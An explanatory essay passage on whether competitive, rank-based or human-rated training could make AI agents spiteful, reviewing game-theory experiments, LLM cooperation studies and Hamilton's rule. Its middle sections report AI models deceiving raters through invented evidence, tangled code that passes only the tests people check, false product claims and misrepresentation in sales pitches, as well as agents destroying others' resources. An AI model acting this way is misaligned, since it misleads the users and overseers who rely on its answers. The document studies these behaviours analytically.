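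Attackers in these games gained nothing from firing the beam, except perhaps by changing how others behaved. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) had earlier examined what happens when attacks are useful. In its game Gathering, two agents collect apples, and an agent hit twice by a beam is removed from the game for a while. The attacker earns no points for this, but it has all the apples to itself until its rival returns.

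Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed away. After 40 million steps of training, agents attacked most when apples were scarce and absences were long. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

Patience otherwise made agents more aggressive, because an attack benefits the attacker only later, when it collects extra apples. For the standard agents, a point lost 1% of its remaining value with each step they had to wait, so an apple 50 steps away counted for about 0.6 points. If a point had lost 10% per step, the same apple would have counted for about 0.005 points, which is hardly worth an attack.

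This is a valid objection to optimism about multi-agent training, because scarcity was enough to make these agents attack even though nobody rewarded them for attacking. Developers who train many agents to compete for limited computing power or customers should expect something similar. But selfishness explains the whole pattern, so it isn't evidence of spite. The agents attacked when removing a rival got them more apples, and they attacked less as that benefit shrank. An agent with a strong wish to see its rival fail would also have attacked when apples were plentiful, even if it lost a few apples by aiming the beam.

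A second game in the same study, Wolfpack, rewarded cooperation. Two wolves chased a prey, and both earned points if they were close together when one caught it. The larger the bonus for a joint capture, the more often they hunted together. Bigger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the hard skill is hitting a moving rival in Gathering and coordinating with a partner in Wolfpack. Greater ability therefore made the agents better at whatever the game rewarded. The networks were very small, with two layers of 32 units each, so the finding is weak evidence of how much ability matters in modern systems.

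### Rewarding kindness and rewarding fairness

Developers who want cooperative agents can add a prosocial term to the reward, so that other agents' results count too. Macé and colleagues recommend this as a precaution against spite, but some prosocial terms reward harm in certain situations.

Suppose an agent has 10 points and its partner has 20, and the agent can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of its partner's. Under the formula used by Grund and colleagues, this always makes the agent worse off, because its own payoff and its partner's both fall. But the attack also cuts the gap between them from 10 points to 8, so an agent that applies the fairness test from team learning would approve of it. Under some conditions, this agent will give up its own points to make its partner worse off, even though it isn't hostile to its partner as such.

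The angle formula has the same problem. An agent with a target of 45° that earns 1 point while the others average 3 is better off, by its own standard, if the others drop to 1. Even the "selfish" agents with a target of 0° are not strictly indifferent to others. When such an agent has a positive reward, its penalty is smallest if the others get nothing, yet these agents still gave up the beam.

Agents that optimize only the total payoff are easy to exploit, which is a problem for the simplest approach of rewarding agents for what others gain and leaving out fairness. McAvoy and colleagues tested a learner that optimized only the combined payoff, and it tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. A learner that optimized only fairness achieved equal but low payoffs. The fairness test protects the team learner from exploitation, partly by leading it to accept losses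 if its partner loses more, so some willingness to harm may be hard to separate from the ability to defend oneself.

People show the same mixture. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. Against either program, participants would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. With a generous program, they cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds and 85% in the last three. With an extortionate program, which took a larger share of the gains from cooperation, they still cooperated only 33% of the time at the end. McAvoy and colleagues attribute this to a desire for fairness. Spite would also explain why people gave up money to keep an opponent from earning more, so their choices alone don't establish the motive. The difference between the programs disappeared in a related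 experiment when people knew they were playing a computer.

The formulas above require the training system to have access to every agent's reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) is about cooperation among agents that can't observe each other's rewards, and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) is about incentives to cooperate when the underlying rewards change.

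Commercial pressure could keep developers from using such methods even if they work. *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, requires students to explain why AI companies would avoid training agents to dislike inequality without outside pressure. One answer, suggested elsewhere in the course, is that most people and companies would rather have an assistant that gets good deals for them than one that always puts the common good first.

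### Cooperation over generations of language models

The experiments described so far used agents trained only on their game. Language models have already learned a great deal about cooperation and conflict from human writing. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether groups of language models would become more cooperative under selection.

Twelve agents started with 10 units each and took turns to be donors. The recipient got double whatever the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Donors therefore saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round, along with a short record of earlier donations by its partners. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The game then began again, for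 a total of ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times for each of three models that are now old. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, and it did so in three of its five runs. The first generation in those three runs gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. These starting points are well below the 80% to 90% mentioned earlier for Claude. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs to start above some threshold of generosity or it will end up in mutual defection, though five runs are too few to establish this. GPT-4o became slightly less generous over time, and Gemini 1.5 Flash became more generous in some runs but later lost those gains.

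These results are evidence against any simple rule that selection between agents makes them hostile. Agents survived by ranking in the top half, which gave them some reason to hold others back, but three of the Claude groups still became more generous. However, every agent in a group ran on the same model, which may have made cooperation easier. Selection also acted only on written strategies, so the results don't show that competition taught any model to be kind.

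In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Agents based on Gemini did this in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer on average. GPT-4o agents did it in 1.65% of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06%. An agent never met its target again, so it could not benefit if the target behaved better afterwards. This makes the destruction look more like spite than anything in the apple games. But destroying a rival's units could also help an agent reach the top half, and the instructions described the option as punishment, which may have encouraged agents to use it on anyone who had given too little. Researchers could separate these motives by letting agents spend units to destroy others' units when no one has misbehaved and survival doesn't depend on rank.

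### Cooperation within a team

Agents can also learn to cooperate with some agents in order to beat others. OpenAI Five, the system that OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2, is a clear example. It controlled a team of five heroes and beat the human world champions in April 2019. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI used a setting called "team spirit", written τ, to determine how far the heroes shared their rewards:

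hero's reward = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, the team's average is 2. With τ at 0.3, that hero gets 7.6 points and each teammate gets 0.6. With τ at 1, all five get 2. OpenAI wanted heroes to act for the whole team, so it aimed for a τ of 1. It began with lower values because a hero learns basic skills faster when its reward depends mainly on its own actions. In a later training run, τ started at 0.3 and rose to 0.8.

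The same reward system also made heroes benefit from their enemies' losses, because OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. A hero that died lost 1 point, which lowered its team's average by 0.2. Every hero on the other team therefore gained 0.2 points, even those that played no part in the death. The system trained by self-play, so versions of one network controlled both teams, and only the reward determined which heroes a hero should help and which it should harm.

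As with StarCraft, we can't tell from the matches whether the system was spiteful, but the reward shows that a system can be trained for cooperation and hostility at once. Even the existing example Hubinger gives for his proposal, OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, pits a team of hiders against a team of seekers.

Research on people suggests that being kind to their own group does not necessarily make them less hostile to outsiders. McKee and colleagues cite a 2010 study of competing groups by Carsten de Dreu. According to its title, social value orientation, the trait that the angles above represent, "moderates ingroup love but not outgroup hate". If AI agents are similar, a prosocial reward that covers only team-mates could make them better allies without making them safer for outsiders.

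The outsiders could be people. Hubinger worries that even if developers found the right way to reward cooperation, the agents might cooperate with each other but not with humans, much as humans might not cooperate with very different aliens. Developers could try to prevent this by training the agents with people, or good imitations of them, as partners. Developers could then use the help-or-harm choice described earlier to test whether the agents treat human strangers worse than AI ones.

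## The view that human scoring brings its own dangers

A system that trains alone on human ratings has no partner to exploit or rival to hold back, so its score doesn't reward harming other agents. But its score does depend on how good its answers look to its raters, and critics of human scoring think this teaches systems to mislead the people they are supposed to help. If they are right, a developer who gives up competitive training to avoid spite may end up with a dishonest system instead.

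### Why seeming right can pay better than being right

Human raters often can't tell whether an answer is true. Suppose a model's best guess at a hard question has a 30% chance of being right. If the model admits that it doesn't know, raters approve 40% of the time. If it guesses confidently, they approve 80% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, because they miss most errors. Guessing then wins approval about 70% of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.65), so training favours it even though the guess is usually wrong.

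If the raters approved only 10% of wrong answers, they would approve the guess 31% of the time, and training would favour the admission. With these invented numbers, training favours the admission whenever raters approve fewer than about 23% of wrong answers. So whether human scoring rewards honesty depends largely on how many errors the raters catch.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, long or flattering. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for human scoring. A model that learns to agree with people and flatter them for approval is called sycophantic.

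None of this is spite, because a model that misleads a rater is rewarded for the rater's approval, and would get the same reward even if the error did the rater no harm. It should also stop misleading the rater when honest answers score higher, whereas a spiteful agent would accept a lower score to make the rater worse off.

### Models that learned to mislead their raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether standard training could make a model misleading without anyone intending it. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The team trained small open models by reinforcement learning, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten programming students had ten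 minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions; reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs; reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

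The models barely became more accurate. On the questions, they learned to argue consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence, such as statistics. On the programs, they wrote tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the few that the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

However, the training on questions had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. The model in training saw so little of the passage that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When the researchers reran the experiment, the model learned to choose the same letter almost every time. They then switched to a newer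 model, gave both it and the reward model the full passages, and made some smaller changes. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

They corrected only the version with general chatbot preferences and didn't repeat the human evaluation. On the programming task, they found that the training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't run a corrected version. Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they withheld the passage on purpose because real raters don't have time to check long documents. They add that many developers with less computing power also cut off long inputs.

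The critique greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary human scoring. It suggests that a model learns to be right if it has the information it needs and the scorer can recognise a right answer. The original result still shows that training can improve persuasion instead when the scorer can't check the answers. Further support comes from Wen and colleagues' test of rewarding the models for true correctness, which made them more accurate and led people to approve their wrong outputs far less often. Raters can usually check an answer about a short story if they have the story, but they may not be able to check a large program or a month of research.

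### Disregard for truth

Chandna and colleagues accept that scoring by approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in released products, though the developers of those products were optimising for feedback from users, not paid raters. Users often react to an answer before they find out whether it was true.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models trained for this kind of immediate satisfaction. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth to hide it.

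In their simulated shop, a buyer who could see only prices asked an assistant for a product with a certain feature. The assistant could see the product specifications. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or gave no information about it. The next table shows how often one small model, Llama-3-8B, told the buyer that the product had the feature.

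| What the assistant's table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training might simply have confused the model. To check, Liang and colleagues put the same facts to it as multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability *p* that it gave to a statement being true. They then compared *p* with the model's explicit claim *y*, which is 1 if it said the statement was true and 0 if it said it was false:

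Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between *p* and *y*|

The index is near 0 for an honest model, whose claims and beliefs have a correlation near 1, and also for a consistent liar, whose correlation is near −1. It is near 1 for a model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs. Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained model's beliefs were still largely accurate but that it had become less committed to reporting them.

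An AI model classified the assistant's claims. It also sorted answers into types of bullshit for other parts of the study, and two studies with human participants checked that sorting. The participants barely agreed with each other about what counted as bullshit, though the AI model matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time. The shop results are probably more reliable, because it is easier to tell whether an assistant claimed that a phone supports 5G than whether its answer lacks substance.

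An assistant like this costs buyers money but gains nothing from their loss. This is closer to selfishness than to spite, because the assistant has no concern for the buyer.

### Competing for an audience

Companies compete for people's approval, so a market could combine the dangers of competition with those of human scoring. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated three such markets. The title alludes to an essay about competition that drives everyone to sacrifice what they value.

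The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions told the models to stay true to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. For each training item, the model wrote two drafts, and GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each member wrote down some thoughts about the drafts and chose one.

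El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the draft that most of the audience chose, together with the reasoning that led to it, and trains the model to make that draft more likely. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought. It minimises

−log π(winning draft | item) − Σ log π(thoughts of member *i* | item, both drafts)

where π is the probability that the model gives to a text and the sum covers all 20 members. The second term tells the model why a draft won, which a simple vote doesn't.

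The simulated audience then compared outputs from the trained and untrained models side by side. In the table, a gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the time. Another model, GPT-4o, checked each output for problems. The arrows show how the percentage of outputs with a problem changed.

| Model and method | Sales gain | Misrepresented products | Election gain | Unsupported numbers in speeches | Social media gain | Unsupported numbers in posts |
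|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91 → 1.43 | 2.41 | 5.70 → 6.97 | 5.44 | 1.66 → 3.97 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91 → 1.27 | 3.04 | 5.70 → 7.23 | 7.51 | 1.66 → 4.79 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28 → 2.41 | 4.16 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 2.82 | 7.78 → 6.64 |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28 → 2.60 | 4.87 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 2.43 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Most kinds of dishonesty increased, but the link with competitive success is weaker than El and Zou suggest in their summary. They report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 to about 15 bad pitches in 1,024, although its sales hardly improved. On social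 media, Llama became more popular while inventing fewer numbers.

The campaign speeches came closest to hostility. Populist language rose from 26.7% of Qwen's speeches to about 30%, and from 23.0% of Llama's to between 24% and 25%. In one example, a speech that had called the candidate a defender of the Constitution became an attack on the "radical progressive left". But such attacks won votes from the simulated audience, and nothing suggests the models would have made attacks that lost votes.

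The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Unsupported numbers in speeches didn't change on average. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour had risen with the first audience but fell slightly with this one.

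Real people also preferred the sales pitches Llama wrote after training with text feedback to those it wrote before, in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). El and Zou treat these choices as independent, although only 38 people made them, so the result is less certain than their statistics imply. The test also didn't measure whether the pitches had misled anyone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise invented claims, which could make training on their choices less harmful.

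The automated checks are also crude. The disinformation check flags any number that isn't in the source. It caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a correct number from elsewhere and miss a falsehood that contained no numbers. People verified only 20 outputs for each type of problem, which is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%. That rate would badly distort the results when just 1% to 3% of pitches misrepresent a product.

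The study is better evidence about training for approval than about competition. In training, the model's two drafts competed with each other, and a draft could win only by appealing more to the audience, not by sabotaging the other. This is close to ordinary human scoring, in which raters also choose between two answers by the same system, except that here simulated people did the choosing. El and Zou didn't train a model on approval without a competing draft, so their results don't show that competition made anything worse.

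### Bluffing an opponent

Competitive training can teach deception too, especially in games with hidden information. Pluribus, a poker program that trained by self-play and beat professional players in 2019, learned to bluff because bluffing wins money.

A simplified game shows why. Two players each put 1 point into a pot. One draws a card that only she can see and that is equally likely to win or lose. She may bet 2 more points, and her opponent must then match the bet or give up the pot. If she bets only with winning cards, a sensible opponent gives up whenever she bets, so she takes the 2-point pot half the time and gets 1 point on average. If she also bets with half of her losing cards, a third of her bets are bluffs. The opponent then does equally well by matching or giving up, and she gets 1.5 points on average whatever the opponent does.

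The bluffs work only because she keeps them rare enough. If she bluffed more often, a good opponent would match every bet and she would lose points. In self-play, the opponent is another version of the same system and learns to exploit excessive bluffing, so both sides end up bluffing at close to this rate.

Human raters don't learn at the same speed as the system they score, and a fixed reward model doesn't learn at all while the system trains against it. A trick that fools the reward model can therefore keep working until developers notice and retrain it. Raters and users, unlike poker players, don't expect bluffs and usually take an assistant's answer as an honest attempt to help.

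Neither kind of deception is evidence of spite. A selfish poker player and a spiteful one bluff equally often, because the game is zero-sum. But deceiving raters could make spite harder to find. Developers judge a system's character largely by its answers, and human scoring rewards answers that make a good impression.

### Spite learned from people

Human scoring may also fail to remove spite that a model has already picked up. Before anyone rates its answers, a language model learns to predict human writing, including feuds, revenge stories and bitter arguments. To predict these well, it has to learn what a vengeful person is likely to do next. The model can then produce vengeful behaviour, though this training doesn't make it vengeful, because it has to predict forgiving people as well. Ratings later help determine how often the finished system behaves vengefully.

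Suppose a user says that a business partner cheated him and asks what to do. One answer shares his anger and suggests ways to ruin the partner. Another suggests recovering the money and moving on. If 60% of raters prefer the vengeful answer, the reward model gives it a lead of about 0.41, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6. Reinforcement learning then raises the odds of the higher-scoring answer. With the usual penalty for drifting from the reference version, the best possible policy multiplies the odds by

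e^(lead / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.1, a common value in direct preference optimisation, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that had given the two answers equally often would now give the vengeful one 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a modest preference among raters could still become a near-constant habit in the model.

That habit might just be sycophancy, since an angry user likes to hear that revenge is justified. It would be spite only if making the partner suffer were also one of the model's goals, for example if the model gave up some of its own reward to hurt him when nobody would approve.

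Models could also learn from human negotiators to believe that every deal is zero-sum, which Macé and colleagues give as one way an AI could acquire spite. Suppose two companies negotiate over price and delivery date. The first company values getting its way on price at 8 points and on delivery date at 2, and the second values them the other way around. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5 points. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, each gets 8. A negotiator who thinks the deal is zero-sum assumes they would lose a lot by conceding anything the other side wants, and so misses the trade.

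This can be an honest mistake, even though it may look like hostility. Once the negotiator learns what each issue is worth to the other side, it should accept the trade. An agent that understood the payoffs and still preferred 5 points each to 8 points each would have to care more about the other side's loss than about its own gain. Human ratings may not correct the mistake, because raters usually see the negotiating plan but not the resulting deal, and a tough plan can look like a good one.

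### Marking spite down and filtering it out

Defenders of human scoring can reply that the same process works against spite. If 60% of raters prefer the calm answer for the cheated businessman, then by the calculation above, training makes the model give that answer almost every time. Developers can also tell raters to mark vengeful answers down, or write down principles and have an AI compare answers against them, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI.

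This is an advantage over scoring that depends only on who wins, which rewards a hostile win as much as a fair one. Developers could also penalize spite in competitive training, but the penalty would have to outweigh whatever the system gained by doing harm.

However, raters can only penalise the spite they see. A system that is vengeful only after a serious provocation, or only towards other AIs, may never show it in ordinary conversations with raters, so developers would have to stage such situations. Even then, a system could learn to describe revenge as fairness or deterrence, and a rater who reads only the description might approve.

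Filtering the training data works earlier, before the model has learned the behaviour, but it is hard to decide what to remove. Cutting every account of revenge would lose much of history and literature, and might make the model worse at recognising spite in others. A narrower filter could target texts that approve of revenge, but it would have to judge the writer's attitude as well as the subject. The demonstrations and preference pairs that developers commission should be easier to filter, because there are far fewer of them and developers control how people produce them.

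Companies can also filter what their customers train models to do. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe. It accepted the sales and social media tasks, although the same kind of training had made both Qwen and Llama misrepresent products more often.

There seems to be no direct test of whether marking spite down or filtering the data makes a model less spiteful.

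### Cooperation in 25 language models

Models already in use differ widely in how they treat partners. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from economics and game theory. In the ten cooperation games, which include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models behaved much more alike in auctions and coordination games.

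The full range overstates the difference, because the models at its two ends faced different opponents.

| Models | Opponents | Least cooperative | Most cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, mostly cheaper models | Each other, themselves and fixed strategies | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |
| 9 frontier models | Fixed strategies only | GPT-5.3, 23.0% | Claude Opus 4.6, 71.5% |

The fixed strategies were simple rules such as always cooperating, always defecting or copying the other player's last move. The gaps within each group are still large. However, the frontier models' scores are less precise because each model played each game only once against each strategy.

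Low cooperation does not by itself show spite. In the standard prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores more whatever the partner does, so a selfish player who considers only the current round will always defect. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, cooperating 2.1% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 1.0% after its partner had defected. Over ten rounds this can lower its total score, because some partners would have kept cooperating if it had. But short-sightedness explains that loss without any wish to hurt the partner.

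Two other games in the study could provide more evidence about spite. In the ultimatum game, a player can reject a low offer so that both players get nothing. In third-party punishment, an observer can give up some of their own payoff to reduce the payoff of someone who shared too little. In both games a player gives something up to hurt another, although the motive could be punishment rather than spite. Neither game counts towards the cooperation scores.

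Affonso calls three of the Gemini models "grudge-holders" and compares them to the grim trigger strategy, which never forgives a defection. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 83.6% of the time after its partner cooperated and 0.3% of the time after its partner defected. But a player that copied its partner's last move would also never cooperate right after a defection. To identify a grudge, researchers would need to know whether the model starts cooperating again once its partner does.

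The final round is better evidence of motives, because the partner can no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, so it seems to have cooperated only while it could benefit from doing so. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have reasoned ahead to the end of the game.

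Affonso attributes the differences between developers mainly to how they train their models, and suggests that constitutional AI may explain why the Claude models resemble each other, but he says observational data can't establish the cause. The models also differ in size, data and design, and the gap between Anthropic's cheaper models (about 40%) and its frontier models (about 70%) could partly reflect their different opponents.

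Comparisons within the cheaper group avoid that problem. There, cooperation fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for its GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. If all of these models had some training on human or AI ratings, as is standard for chatbots, then such training is compatible with widely different levels of cooperation. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to run the experiment proposed earlier, training copies of one model under different kinds of scoring.

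## Does scoring by rank reward harming others?

Macé and colleagues worry that keeping the agents that do best relative to the others could make spite a direct proxy for reward. How strongly such selection rewards harm depends on how much an agent loses by causing it, how much damage it does and how many agents are compared.

### When a harmful act pays

Suppose *n* agents train in one pool, and one of them can do something that costs it *c* points and takes *h* points from a single rival. Under absolute scoring, its score changes by −*c*, so the act never pays unless it brings some later benefit. Now suppose developers score each agent on its own points minus the average of its rivals' points. The act lowers that average by *h*/(*n* − 1), so the agent's relative score changes by

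*h*/(*n* − 1) − *c*

and the act pays whenever *h*/(*n* − 1) is greater than *c*. The table shows the result when *c* is 1 and *h* is 5.

| Agents in the pool | Change under absolute scoring | Fall in the rivals' average | Change under relative scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 5.00 | +4.00 |
| 5 | −1 | 1.25 | +0.25 |
| 6 | −1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.56 | −0.44 |

Comparing each agent with the average of the whole pool, including itself, would multiply each relative change by (*n* − 1)/*n*. The changes would be smaller, especially in small pools, but the break-even point would still be six.

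A large pool therefore gives some protection, but only if the harmful act lowers the agent's own score and hurts just one rival. If the agent loses no points, the act raises its relative score in a pool of any size. If the act takes 5 points from every rival, for example by polluting a river they all depend on, the rivals' average falls by 5. An agent that loses 1 point by doing this gains 4 points of relative score, however large the pool is.

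Relative scoring also discourages agents from helping each other. Consider a trade that gives an agent 1 point and its partner 5. In a pool of five, the trade lowers the agent's relative score by 0.25, so training would teach it to refuse, even though both agents would gain points. The same trade would raise the agent's relative score in a pool of ten, so training would teach it to accept.

The relative scores of all the agents always add up to zero, so this kind of scoring turns a mixed-motive game into a zero-sum one. If five agents stand in a ring and each attacks the next, every agent's own score falls by 6 points and no relative score changes.

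In the apple games described earlier, an agent lost 1 point for firing the beam and its target lost 50, and agents trained on their own rewards learned to stop firing. If the researchers had subtracted from each agent's reward the average reward of the other four players, each hit would have been worth 50/4 − 1, or 11.5 points, and training should have taught the agents to keep firing. Nobody seems to have published this version, which would require changing only the reward.

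The same arithmetic applies to the language-model agents that could spend units to destroy twice as many of a recipient's. In a group of 12, spending 1 unit to destroy 2 changes an agent's relative score by 2/11 − 1, a large loss. It could still benefit an agent just below the survival line that met one just above it. But competition for survival is a poor explanation of why agents based on Gemini did this in one encounter out of seven. Punishment, confusion or hostility already present in the model are more likely explanations.

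### Hamilton's rule and negative relatedness

Biologists have known the formula for decades in another form. Hamilton's rule says that natural selection favours an act when

−*C* + *RB* > 0

where *C* is the cost to the actor, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *R* is their relatedness. The rule is best known for explaining sacrifice for relatives, for whom *R* is positive. A harmful act has a negative *B*, so selection can favour a costly one only if *R* is negative too. Substituting *B* = −*h* and *R* = −1/(*n* − 1) gives exactly the condition above.

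Relatedness can be negative because it measures similarity against an average. Suppose there are five agents and any two of them have a 50% chance of sharing a trait. An agent always shares the trait with itself, so its average similarity to the whole pool, itself included, is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 0.6. Each rival, at 0.5, is less similar to the agent than the average is. Relatedness divides this shortfall by the largest possible excess over the average:

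(0.5 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = −0.25

This is −1/(*n* − 1) with *n* = 5, and any other starting similarity below 100% gives the same answer. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) traces the idea to W. D. Hamilton, who suggested in 1970 that an animal in a small population is negatively related to all the others in it.

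Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, reached a similar conclusion through game theory. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once everyone uses it. The usual definition assumes an infinite population. Schaffer extended it to finite populations and found that a player using a stable strategy acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as raise its own, and that the push to lower theirs is stronger in smaller populations.

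In a pool of *n* agents, selection by relative score therefore favours those that act as if *k*, the weight that the spiteful agent in earlier examples put on its opponent's points, were 1/(*n* − 1). In a pool of three, *k* is one half, which in the bargaining example cut the range of deals that both sides would accept from 4 units to 1.33. In a pool of eleven, *k* is 0.1, and the range is still about 3.3 units. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's definition to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, and likewise found that evolutionarily stable preferences lead players to reject more peaceful divisions and choose violent conflict.

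### Whether this harm counts as spite

Patel and colleagues accept the prediction but deny that the harm is spiteful. When an animal harms a competitor, it reduces the competition that its own offspring face. If the animal gains more from this than it loses by the act, it has more surviving offspring, so the act is selfish in the biological sense. Calculating relatedness as −1/(*n* − 1) obscures this because it counts the actor among the bystanders who benefit from reduced competition. Leaving the actor out and comparing the victim only with the other bystanders gives indiscriminate harm a relatedness of zero. Both versions correctly predict when the harm will spread, but only the second cleanly separates the actor's gain from everyone else's.

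Patel and colleagues' main example is an old proposal that animals spitefully keep others out by holding more territory than they need. They reanalysed a model of this behaviour and got the same optimal territory size as the original researchers, inversely proportional to population size. But an animal approaching that optimum always gained fitness from taking more land. They conclude that true spite requires an animal to direct harm at those less related to it than the bystanders are. Among AIs, this could happen if some of the bystanders were copies of the attacker.

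Their argument carries over well to a pool of AIs that competes for a fixed number of places. An agent that gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 5 ends up with fewer points but may be more likely to survive selection. This counts as spite if we measure points and as selfishness if we measure survival. Neither label identifies the network's goal. That goal might be to rank highly, in which case the network has no reason to hurt anyone once the ranking stops, or it might be to make its rivals fail, which would be spiteful. Selection by rank rewards both goals in the same way, so the algebra shows only that relative scoring can reward harm, not that harm will become a goal.

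### Large populations and small comparisons

Training thousands of agents might not remove the problem, even though the formula may suggest it would. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) shows why. In the standard model of evolution in games, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average. In the paper's model, two individuals meet, and the one that earns less from the encounter may switch to the other's strategy. A strategy can then spread by earning more than the opponents it meets, even if it earns little.

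They call this the spiteful replicator dynamic. It includes a parameter, here written β, that sets how much the head-to-head comparison matters. If *a*(*i*, *j*) is the payoff to strategy *i* against strategy *j*, then strategy *i* grows at the rate

average over opponents *j* of [*a*(*i*, *j*) − β*a*(*j*, *i*)] − (1 − β) × average payoff in the population

When β is 0, the model is the standard one, and the opponent's payoff doesn't matter. When β is 1, a strategy's growth depends only on how far its payoff exceeds its opponents'.

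Morgan and Steiglitz simulated 1,000 players of the Hawk–Dove game, in which two players contest a resource worth 0.4. Two doves split it, a hawk takes everything from a dove, and two hawks fight, which leaves each with −0.1. The table's first and third columns come from their simulations, and the last column follows from the game's payoffs.

| β | Comparison group with the same effect | Hawks out of 1,000 | Average payoff |
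|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinitely large | 667 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 815 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1,000 | −0.100 |
| 0.4 | 3 to 4 | 1,000 | −0.100 |

A player who fights a hawk instead of yielding lowers its own payoff by 0.1 and the hawk's by 0.5. This is the same five-to-one ratio as in the first example, so hawks take over completely when β reaches one fifth, or 0.2. Everyone is then worse off than in a population of doves, who would average 0.2.

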